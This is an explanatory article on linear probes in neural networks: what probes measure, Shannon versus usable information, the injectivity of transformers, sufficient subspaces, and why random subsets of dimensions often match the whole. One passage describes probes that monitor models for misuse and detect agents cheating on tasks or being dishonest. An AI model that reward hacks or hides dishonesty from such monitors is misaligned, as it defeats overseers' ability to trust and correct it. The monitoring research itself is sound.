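# Does probing a subset of dimensions reveal the full information in a neural representation?

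## What is a linear probe, and what is assumed when one is used?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to see whether it can predict some property of the input. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun, or something a developer wants to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

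A linear probe bases its prediction on a small part of what the network has computed, often a single number. The prediction can be accurate even if that part doesn't contain everything the network has computed about the property being predicted, let alone about the input.

### Representations and their parts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. That list, treated as a vector h, is the representation of the input at that layer and token. Its length, called the model's width, is several thousand in current models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company DeepSeek, gives a width of 5,120 and a depth of 40 layers, or about 200,000 numbers per token. The two models in the company's earlier report, *DeepSeek-V4*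 (2026), have widths of 4,096 and 7,168.

These figures can understate how much there is to probe. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which carries its 4,096-wide representation in four parallel streams. Anyone probing this model has to choose which stream, or which mixture of streams, to use.

A dimension is one coordinate of h. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, with the weights given by a vector w of length 1. Projecting h onto w means multiplying each coordinate of h by its weight and adding the results to get one number, h·w. A single dimension is a direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

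A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions, and a subset of dimensions is a subspace aligned with the coordinate axes. Some properties need more than one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle. A circle occupies two directions, and projecting it onto either one gives points from its two halves the same values. The complement of a subspace is what remains of h after removing its component in that subspace. Removing one direction from a 5,120-dimensional representation leaves a complement with 5,119 dimensions.

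Each layer of a language model has a block of neurons that writes to the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each of these neurons adds its activation times a fixed vector to that stream. A neuron is therefore a single dimension inside its block, but its output lies along a direction in the residual stream that usually involves many dimensions.

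### How researchers train a probe

The researcher starts with a set of inputs, each labeled, for example, as noun or verb, or as harmless or harmful. They run the network on every input and store the representation from a chosen layer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a middle layer of Google's Gemini model. A longer text has one representation per token, so their linear probe projects each representation onto the same weight vector and averages the results.

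Next comes the classifier. In the form that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it, the probe computes

softmax(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row of weights for each class, and b has one constant for each class, so Wh + b is a list of scores, one per class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Training does not update the network, so the activations stay fixed. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio were reluctant to use multi-layer probes partly because they would lose this property.

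Freezing the network also speeds up probe training, because the network's activations can be stored and reused. With the image classifier ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 training images per second by running the network and about 6,000 per second by reading stored activations from disk.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out examples that played no part in training. This matters more as representations get wider. A linear classifier on 5,120 dimensions can separate up to 5,121 examples in general position perfectly, however arbitrary the labels, so a perfect score on a small training set may mean nothing at all. If the probe beats chance on held-out data, the property is decodable from the representation by a linear probe. (Researchers have devised a further check, the control task, for probes that succeed by memorising.)

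### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a network represents each of 200 film reviews with three numbers, and a researcher wants to use those numbers to predict whether the reviewer liked the film. Twenty of the reviews are sarcastic, with warm words for films the reviewer disliked and harsh words for films the reviewer liked.

| Wording | Language | Sarcastic | h | Verdict | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
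| Warm | English | No | (7, 1, 0) | Positive | 45 |
| Warm | French | No | (−1, 7, 0) | Positive | 45 |
| Harsh | English | No | (1, −7, 0) | Negative | 45 |
| Harsh | French | No | (−7, −1, 0) | Negative | 45 |
| Warm | English | Yes | (7, 1, 5) | Negative | 5 |
| Warm | French | Yes | (−1, 7, 5) | Negative | 5 |
| Harsh | English | Yes | (1, −7, 5) | Positive | 5 |
| Harsh | French | Yes | (−7, −1, 5) | Positive | 5 |

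The cross-entropy is lowest when b is zero and the rows of W are (0.132, 0.176, 0) for "positive" and (−0.132, −0.176, 0) for "negative". For the first review in the table, the two scores are 1.10 and −1.10, which softmax turns into probabilities of 90% and 10%. The probe classifies 180 of the 200 reviews correctly, and it would be equally accurate on new reviews in the same proportions.

Both rows of W are multiples of the unit vector w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the probe's output depends only on the projection h·w. This projection is 5 for every review with warm wording and −5 for every review with harsh wording. The probe therefore gives 90% for (7, 1, 0), (−1, 7, 0) and (7, 1, 5), although the second review is in another language and the third has the opposite verdict.

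The same holds at any width. If a vector u is perpendicular to every row of W, then Wu = 0 and W(h + u) + b = Wh + b, so changing h along u by any amount does not change the prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a probe for K classes depends on at most K − 1 directions, and a yes-or-no probe depends on one.

### Where probes came from and what they are for

Researchers were training classifiers on frozen representations slightly before the method was called probing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the approach to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. In 2016, Alain and Bengio applied it to the layers of image classifiers, and compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at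 once. In ResNet-50, probes for the 1,000 image categories were wrong 94% of the time near the input and 31% of the time at the last block, and they improved almost continuously in between.

A probe may still receive only a subset of the dimensions. Some layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, were so large that one probe would have taken gigabytes of storage, and Alain and Bengio also worried about overfitting. They therefore gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen features from layers with as many as 426,320. They acknowledged that this favoured the smaller layers, where 1,000 features might be a quarter of the total, and that they saw no simple way to make the comparison fair.

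By 2026, probes are also used to monitor models for misuse or misbehaviour while they run. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the AI company Anthropic wants such monitors because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Probes also need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes for cyber misuse made fewer errors than language models doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect an AI agent cheating on its task. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes for harmfulness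 and dishonesty as a training signal.

Many of these newer probes are not linear. The best ones in Gemini use a learned attention rule to weight tokens, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the linear readout with a small recurrent network, which improved accuracy. The linear probe is still the standard tool for studying what a representation contains, because its dependence on h is easy to state.

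### Ablation and activation patching

A probe's accuracy measures the correlation between a representation and a property. Belinkov points out that the probe and the network are trained separately, so a successful probe does not show whether the network uses the property. To test this, researchers intervene on the representation while the network runs.

Ablation removes a direction, a subspace or a component of the network and measures how the output changes. For a direction with unit vector w, the edited representation is

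h' = h − (h·w)w,

which sets the projection on w to zero and leaves the complement as it was. Applied to the sarcastic English review (7, 1, 5), it gives (4, −3, 5): the warm wording has gone, while the language and the mark of sarcasm are still there.

Activation patching replaces all or part of a representation with its value from another input and again measures how the output changes. A researcher could take the warm English review (7, 1, 0) and replace its projection on w with that of the harsh French review (−7, −1, 0). The result is (1, −7, 0), which is the harsh English review. If the network's output turned negative, that would be evidence that later layers respond to this direction.

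### The assumption

Anyone who uses a linear probe to study a property assumes that the property is represented along directions. Lee and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis and distinguish a strong form, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The circular representation of weekdays is a counterexample to the strong form. Lee and colleagues find that much of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify linear methods.

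A further assumption concerns what lies outside the probed subspace. The weaker form is that the subspace is sufficient for one property, meaning that it holds all the information the representation contains about that property. A developer relies on this form when treating a monitor's low score as evidence that the model has detected nothing harmful. The much stronger form is that the subspace can stand in for the whole representation, which would require it to be sufficient for every property at once.

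The film reviews satisfy neither. Among the 100 reviews with h·w = 5, 90 are positive and 10 are negative, and no rule that uses only this projection can tell them apart. Taking the sign of h·w and reversing it whenever the third number is 5 gives the correct verdict on all 200 reviews. The probe had access to that number during training but gave it zero weight, because sarcasm reverses the verdict in both directions and so favours neither class. Even the most accurate linear classifier using all three numbers gets 10 reviews wrong.

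The second form fails more completely. The projection on w doesn't help predict the language, because half the reviews at each value are English and half are French. Yet the representation determines the language exactly, since projecting it on the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) gives 5 for every English review and −5 for every French one.

Without the 20 sarcastic reviews, the probe would make no mistakes, and w would be enough to determine the verdict, but only for reviews like the remaining ones and only as a yes or no. How much the reviewer liked the film could still depend on other directions. The verdict could also be found elsewhere in the representation, since a network can carry the same information twice. And w would still give no information about the language.

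Real probes can also respond to wording instead of meaning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests in four families of language models. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. We cannot tell from these error rates whether the models had also computed the difference between sounding harmful and being harmful, somewhere outside the direction that each probe used.

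## What does it mean for part of a representation to hold all its information?

The claim that one direction holds all of a model's information about whether a request is harmful could mean three things. It could be about Shannon information, meaning that no computation could predict harmfulness better by also using the rest of the representation. It could be about usable information, for example, that the rest wouldn't help a linear probe. Or it could be about the information the network uses, meaning that the model's own response depends only on that direction. A direction can satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

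### Shannon information

Shannon information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another for an ideal observer, who knows all the probabilities and can carry out any computation. The uncertainty about a property Y is its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. The mutual information between Y and a representation h is

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h),

where H(Y | h) is the average entropy that remains once the observer knows h. In the film-review example, half of the 200 reviews are positive, so the verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. The full representation determines the verdict, so I(Y; h) is 1 bit. The probe's projection h·w leaves a 90:10 split, whose entropy is 0.469 bits, so the projection holds 0.531 bits about the verdict. It holds 0 bits about the language.

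Let B be a matrix whose rows are the directions that a probe may use, so that Bh is the list of projections. The network computes h from the input X, and the researcher computes Bh from h. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, implies that neither step can add information:

I(Y; Bh) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the second "≤" is an equals sign. They studied BERT, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context, and assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context. An ideal observer could then work out the sentence from its vectors. The sentence and its representation are therefore functions of each other, so the inequality holds in both directions: I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; X). On this definition, BERT's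 vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and a researcher knows this before training any probe.

They argued that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so the probability that two sentences would share a vector should be zero. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. This argument makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network doesn't assign vectors at random and could in principle give different sentences the same vector.

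### The injectivity theorem

A function is injective if it never maps two inputs to the same output. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama but not BERT, are injective with probability one. In an injective model, every prompt produces a different representation at the last token.

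The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and that every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series. Softmax and the activation function GELU qualify, but the activation function ReLU does not because it has a corner at zero. The starting weights must come from a continuous probability distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

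The proof begins with two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token representation of s when the network has weights θ, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between the two representations. Because D is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, much as an equation in two variables usually describes a curve and not a region. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If their last tokens differ, one can switch off everything except the token and position embeddings. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position. The weights that make this pair collide thus have probability zero, and since there are finitely many pairs, so do the weights that make any pair collide.

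Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training doesn't move the weights into the colliding set, because a gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Someone could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

They then looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, compared about 5 billion pairs in each model, and found none. They also took the 10 prompts whose representations were closest together, added every possible next token to each, compared 343 billion pairs in Google's Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions.

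An inverse can exist and still be slow to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed representation. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. But it needs the representations at every position, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last position alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2, also with every position available. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidate tokens, which took 27.5 seconds per token.

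### One direction is enough in exact arithmetic

The same kind of argument applies to projections, with an awkward result. Take any finite set of distinct representations h₁, …, h_N and project them onto a direction v. Two of them give the same number only if

v·(hᵢ − hⱼ) = 0,

which means that v is perpendicular to the difference between them. The directions perpendicular to a given vector make up a vanishingly small share of all directions, just as the equator has no area on a globe. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a finite number of such sets still has no area. A direction chosen at random therefore keeps all N representations distinct, with probability one. An ideal observer with a lookup table could then recover h from the single number h·v, so I(Y; h·v) = I(Y; h) for every property Y.

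The film reviews have eight distinct representations. Projecting them onto v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) gives eight different numbers:

| h·v | Verdict | Language |
|---|---|---|
| −4.33 | Negative | English |
| −3.00 | Negative | French |
| −1.00 | Positive | English |
| 0.33 | Positive | French |
| 3.00 | Positive | English |
| 4.33 | Positive | French |
| 6.33 | Negative | English |
| 7.67 | Negative | French |

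This one number determines the verdict, the language and everything else about h. The probe's direction w is one of the rare exceptions, because it is perpendicular to the difference between (7, 1, 0) and (−1, 7, 0) and so gives both the same number. The third coordinate is another, since it takes only two values. The argument covers almost every direction but doesn't guarantee that any particular direction, such as a coordinate axis, determines h.

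Together with the injectivity theorem, this means that one random projection of a language model's last-token representation would identify the entire prompt if the arithmetic were exact. Under the Shannon definition, almost any direction therefore holds all the information, even one picked without looking at the network, so the definition doesn't help in choosing between directions.

### Finite precision

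Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that real networks have limited precision. A coordinate stored in b bits has at most 2ᵇ values, so k coordinates have at most 2ᵏᵇ combinations and can hold at most kb bits of information. For example, a single 16-bit coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can't distinguish all the one-token prompts of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

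For long enough prompts, the bound also applies to the whole representation. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, which at 16 bits per coordinate allows 65,536 bits. Specifying an arbitrary token from its vocabulary takes almost 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible representations, so some of those prompts must collide. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so this is compatible with finding no collisions among 100,000 real texts.

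Projection also brings representations closer together, so rounding is more likely to make them identical. If the difference between two representations points in a random direction, projecting onto k of d dimensions multiplies its squared length by k/d on average. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, kept 128 directions in each of ten language models and found that distances between neighbouring prompts shrank by roughly the amount this formula gives. Keeping one direction out of 4,096 reduces the typical distance by a factor of 64. The closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.129 apart, which would become about 0.002. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 1 and 2 in steps of about 0.008, so a pair that close would often round to the same value.

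Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested the effect of rounding all the coordinates. If every pair of d-dimensional representations is at least m apart, rounding each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step smaller than m/√d can't cause a collision, because each vector moves by at most half the step times √d, which is less than m/2. In an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit coordinates and 1,713 colliding pairs with 4-bit ones, mostly in the deeper layers.

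A small subset can still hold all the information about one simple property. A yes-or-no property has at most 1 bit of entropy, which fits in a single 16-bit coordinate. The bit bound limits how well a few dimensions can identify the input, but it rarely matters for the properties people probe for.

### Usable information

A trained probe may not extract all the information in a representation, as measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Anyone who can recover a word from its BERT vector can look up its fastText vector, so by the data-processing inequality BERT must hold at least as much information about parts of speech. Yet when they trained neural networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, their estimates of this information were lower for BERT than for fastText in six of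 them, including Turkish, where the gap was 0.13 bits. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning from finite data and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes a representation and returns a probability for each value of Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

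H_V(Y | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Y)].

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no representation and must always give the same probabilities. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | h).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains the linear softmax probes, H_V(Y | h) is the cross-entropy of the best one.

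In the film-review example, the best linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, so the linearly usable information about the verdict is 0.531 bits out of the 1 bit that h contains. Adding a fourth coordinate, (h·w)(1 − 0.4h₃), where h₃ is the third number in h, raises the usable information to 1 bit. This coordinate equals 5 for every positive review and −5 for every negative one, so a linear probe can get arbitrarily close to zero loss. The Shannon information stays at 1 bit because the new coordinate is a function of the old ones. If the predictors can multiply coordinates together, the original h already has 1 bit of usable information, because they can compute the same product from it.

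So processing can increase usable information, and the amount depends on who is predicting. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same Shannon information about the sender's plans for an observer with unlimited computing power, but a human reader can use only the plain text. Layers of a network can do something similar to decryption, which is how Alain and Bengio's probes could improve with depth even though no layer can add Shannon information about the image. *Data Checklist* (2024), discussing features of datasets, describes such processing as only making existing information more usable.

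The definition still assumes that someone can find the best predictor in the family. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) also limited the amount of training data, measuring the information that a learner gains after a given number of examples. This measure can be negative, because a learner with little data may fit noise in a wide representation and predict worse than it would without the representation. For the same reason, a probe with a few dimensions can outscore one with all of them when labels are scarce. With enough data, the measure approaches usable information, under some technical conditions.

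Confusing the two kinds of information leads to wrong conclusions. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicted answers to four-choice exam questions from a model's final layer. Its accuracy was 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on a version with weights restricted to three values. Guessing gives 25%. The paper interprets this as evidence that the information is "substantially absent" from the converted model. But the probe shows only that the answer is not linearly usable. If the representation still identifies the question, an ideal observer could work out the answer. The researchers had checked their probe on artificial representations that encoded the answer linearly, which can't show whether the probe would miss an answer encoded some other way.

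### Sufficient subspaces

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, define sufficiency formally as Y ⊥ X | XB: the property Y is independent of X given XB. Their X is the representation, written as a row, and not the input. In the notation used above, the condition is

I(Y; h | Bh) = 0, or equivalently I(Y; Bh) = I(Y; h).

The smallest number of directions that achieves this is the sufficient dimension.

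One of their constructions shows how this differs from counting useful coordinates. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, let Y be the sign of S, and let the representation be (S + N, N). The first coordinate predicts Y correctly 75% of the time, and the second is pure noise that predicts Y no better than chance. Subtracting the second from the first gives S, which determines Y. The single direction (1, −1) is therefore sufficient, but no proper subset of the coordinates is. A researcher who tested each coordinate separately would discard the second one, reducing accuracy from 100% to 75%.

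S and N are continuous, so infinitely many representations share each projection and most directions do lose information. With a finite set of prompts and exact arithmetic, almost every direction would pass the test. For real networks the more useful condition replaces Shannon information with usable information. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define the conditional version, which in this notation is

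I_V(h → Y | Bh) = H_V(Y | Bh) − H_V(Y | h, Bh).

A subspace is sufficient for the family V when this is zero. For the film verdict, w is sufficient for linear probes, because no linear probe on the full h has a lower cross-entropy than the best one on w, but it is not sufficient for predictors that can multiply coordinates. The direction v = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3) holds all the Shannon information about the language but is not sufficient for linear probes. No single cutoff on h·v classifies more than 145 of the 200 reviews correctly, while a linear probe on h classifies all 200 correctly.

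Sufficiency also depends on the property chosen. If a subspace is sufficient for Y in the Shannon sense, it is sufficient for anything that Y determines. Almudévar and Ortega prove this for pairs of representations, and the result carries over to subspaces. For example, a subspace sufficient for a film's star rating is also sufficient for whether the rating is above three stars, but a subspace sufficient for the latter may not be sufficient for the exact rating. The most detailed property is the input itself, so a subspace sufficient for the input is sufficient for every property the input determines. Only such a subspace can replace the whole representation.

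### Information the network uses

Both kinds of information describe what an outside observer could predict from h. The network's later layers also take h as input, but their weights are fixed, and they may respond to different directions from those the observer uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's internal states contain no information beyond its input, so the interesting questions are how the model organises that information and whether it uses it.

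*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that early in the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could be used to decode from the representation whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own readout, which turns representations into scores for the next token, did not yet express the difference. The probe and the readout depended on different directions. In the smaller Pythia-1B, replacing an early readout with the one from the end of training raised accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%, even though the early representations were unchanged.

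A subspace holds everything the network uses for some behaviour if changing its complement leaves that behaviour unchanged. Testing this requires ablation or activation patching. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it.

### What each experiment measures

Usable information is the easiest of the three to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for suitably limited families, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Shannon information is much harder to estimate for long vectors. A probe's cross-entropy on new data gives a lower limit on Shannon information, since an ideal observer would do at least as well, but it gives no upper limit, so a failed probe can't show that information is missing.

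| Experiment | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Search for collisions, or recover the prompt from h | Shannon information about the input |
| Train a probe on h | Usable information about one property, for that kind of probe |
| Train the same kind of probe on Bh and on h, and compare their losses | Whether the subspace is sufficient for that kind of probe |
| Ablate or patch a subspace while the network runs | Whether the network's output depends on that subspace |

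## Why do randomly chosen dimensions often do almost as well as all of them?

A subset of dimensions reveals the whole representation if one can calculate the other dimensions from it. This is possible when all the representations lie in a subspace smaller than the full space. Suppose a network has four dimensions, but every representation it computes has the form

(a, b, a + b, 2a)

for some numbers a and b. These vectors fill only a two-dimensional subspace, and two suitable coordinates determine all four. If the second and third coordinates are −1 and 2, then b = −1, a = 2 − (−1) = 3, and the whole vector must be (3, −1, 2, 6). The first and fourth coordinates wouldn't be enough, because one is always twice the other and neither depends on b. The other five pairs all work, so a random choice of two coordinates would succeed five times in six.

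In general, if the representations lie in an r-dimensional subspace, we can write h = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix with r columns and z is a list of r numbers. The chosen coordinates are h_S = U_S z, where U_S contains the corresponding r rows of U. If U_S is invertible, then

h = U U_S⁻¹ h_S.

Because the recovery of h from h_S is linear, for every linear probe on h there is a linear probe on h_S that makes the same predictions. The same subset is therefore sufficient for linear probes of every property.

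### Recovering a hidden state from output probabilities

The output of a language model is a real example. The model multiplies its final representation h, which has D coordinates, by a matrix with one row wᵢ for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. After softmax, the log-probability of token i is

log pᵢ = wᵢ·h − log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h).

The last term is the same for every token, so it disappears when we subtract the log-probability of a reference token, here the last one:

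log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V)·h.

Each difference is a linear equation in the D unknown coordinates of h. Together, D differences give Ah, where A is a D × D matrix. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to recover the final hidden state up to a linear map. If A has full rank, Ah keeps all the information in h, and anyone who knows the rows wᵢ can invert A to obtain h.

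A poor choice of tokens can make A nearly singular, like the bad pair of coordinates in the small example. Nazir and colleagues therefore use D + 100 randomly chosen tokens. Based on an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width, they calculate that about 4,600 of its 100,277 log-probabilities would be enough.

### Diffused redundancy

Usually no exact formula connects the dimensions of a network's hidden layer, so researchers have to measure how much a subset reveals. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) did this in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, using image classifiers already trained on the ImageNet photographs. They chose neurons at random from the penultimate layer and trained a linear probe on their activations to classify a different set of images. They compared its test accuracy with that of a probe trained on the whole layer.

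Small random subsets often did nearly as well as the full layer, and different subsets of the same size gave similar results. Nanda and colleagues named this diffused redundancy: the information is redundant because a part can do the work of the whole, and diffused because it doesn't matter much which part one takes. Their measure is

DR = 1 − f/d,

where d is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that reaches, on average, a given share of the full accuracy. They estimated the average from five random subsets of each size. The table gives DR for a share of 90%, in other words the proportion of neurons that one can discard while keeping 90% of the full accuracy.

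| Model | Neurons | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 80% | 50% | 95% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needs only about 205 for CIFAR10, which has ten classes, but about 1,640 for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR100 has 100 classes, yet ResNet50 needs at most half its neurons for it.

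Redundancy also depends on the layer's width. The CIFAR10 percentages correspond to between about 100 and 205 neurons for every model in the table, although the widest layer has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest. So VGG16's 95% partly reflects the width of its layer. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, the redundancy decreased, and a version with eight neurons needed almost all of them.

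The researchers tested 30 models. Those trained on a larger version of ImageNet, or on images altered to fool them, had more redundancy. Two methods that discourage neurons from depending on one another made almost no difference, although the researchers had expected these methods to spread information more widely.

### Why many subsets work

Nanda and colleagues compared random neurons with principal components, which are the directions along which the representations vary most. Probes trained on fewer than about 20% of the neurons did worse than probes trained on the same number of top principal components. Above that, the two performed about equally well, so a large enough random subset captures roughly as much of the useful variation as the top principal components do.

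Random projections of the layer did clearly worse than the same number of random neurons. In exact arithmetic, almost any projection would keep the images distinct, so the difference must come from how easily a linear probe can use the information. The network's learned neurons seem to be better directions for a linear probe than random mixtures of them.

Averaging offers a simple explanation for why so many subsets work. Imagine a layer of 100 neurons, each equal to a signal s plus its own independent noise. The signal is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. A probe can average the neurons and look at the sign of the result:

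| Neurons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% |
| 25 | 95.2% |
| 50 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 99.96% |

None of the 100 neurons is a copy of another, and each predicts poorly by itself, but any 50 of them predict almost as well as all 100.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports evidence for this kind of explanation. The experiment kept a random set of neurons in the final representation of a wide image classifier, set the others to zero, and measured the network's accuracy. It used 500 random sets of each size. Sets above a certain size behaved much like complete networks of the same width. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halved it, a slower decline than in the simple example. The proposed mechanism is that a large enough set contains the information in the full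 representation plus some statistically independent noise.

Training can produce this redundancy. *Shannon observables* (2025) reports that in a network learning to recognise handwritten digits, information about the digit generally became more redundant over training and less dependent on particular neurons. But some redundancy is already in the data. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) reports that many different subspaces of the raw pixels predict an image's label, and that a trained network doesn't completely remove this overlap. For example, a classifier may need only the hull, the water or the horizon to recognise a picture of a ship.

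### Text embeddings

A text embedding represents a whole text as one vector, which search systems and classifiers use in place of the text. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 14 tasks that involved finding the documents that match a query and 12 that involved classifying texts.

With a random half of the dimensions removed, every encoder kept at least 95% of its classification performance. Five of the six kept at least 94% of their retrieval performance, and the sixth, Contriever, kept 87%. The paper describes the losses as less than 10%, which is true except for Contriever's retrieval.

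Takeshita and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time. With the encoder E5-large, 430 of the 1,024 removals raised the average classification score. They call these 430 dimensions "degrading" and propose that removing dimensions at random does little damage because it takes out harmful ones along with useful ones.

The individual effects are tiny. E5-large's scores all stayed between about 0.714 and 0.715, whichever dimension was removed. Averaging could produce the same pattern, because removing one of the 100 neurons in the example above lowers accuracy by 0.003 percentage points, which could easily look like a gain on a finite test set. Still, removing many degrading dimensions together raised the retrieval score of one encoder, Sentence-T5, above its original level.

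No dimension of any encoder hurt performance on all 13 retrieval datasets in this part of the study. More than 20% of the dimensions of one encoder, MPNet, hurt performance on five of the datasets, but this could be a coincidence. If each dimension had an independent 40% chance of hurting performance on each dataset, about 22% of dimensions would do so on exactly five.

Takeshita and colleagues doubt that random subsets do well because dimensions duplicate each other, since the drop in performance from removing half the dimensions didn't rise and fall with the average correlation between them during training. I don't think this rules out averaging as an explanation.

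In the averaging example, half of the neurons are almost as good as all of them, even though the correlation between two neurons is only 0.1. The average correlation in the T5 models was similarly low, at about 0.09.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, removed a much larger share of the dimensions. They usually kept the first few and confirmed that keeping random ones gave similar results. Two large encoders that take an instruction along with the text, gte-Qwen2 and SFR-2, lost very little classification performance with eight dimensions, about 0.2% of the total. With two dimensions, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly higher than the smaller E5-large with all 1,024.

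The models got steadily worse at retrieval and at judging how similar two sentences are as more dimensions were removed, but the losses were modest at first. With 512 of its 3,584 dimensions, gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points on retrieval.

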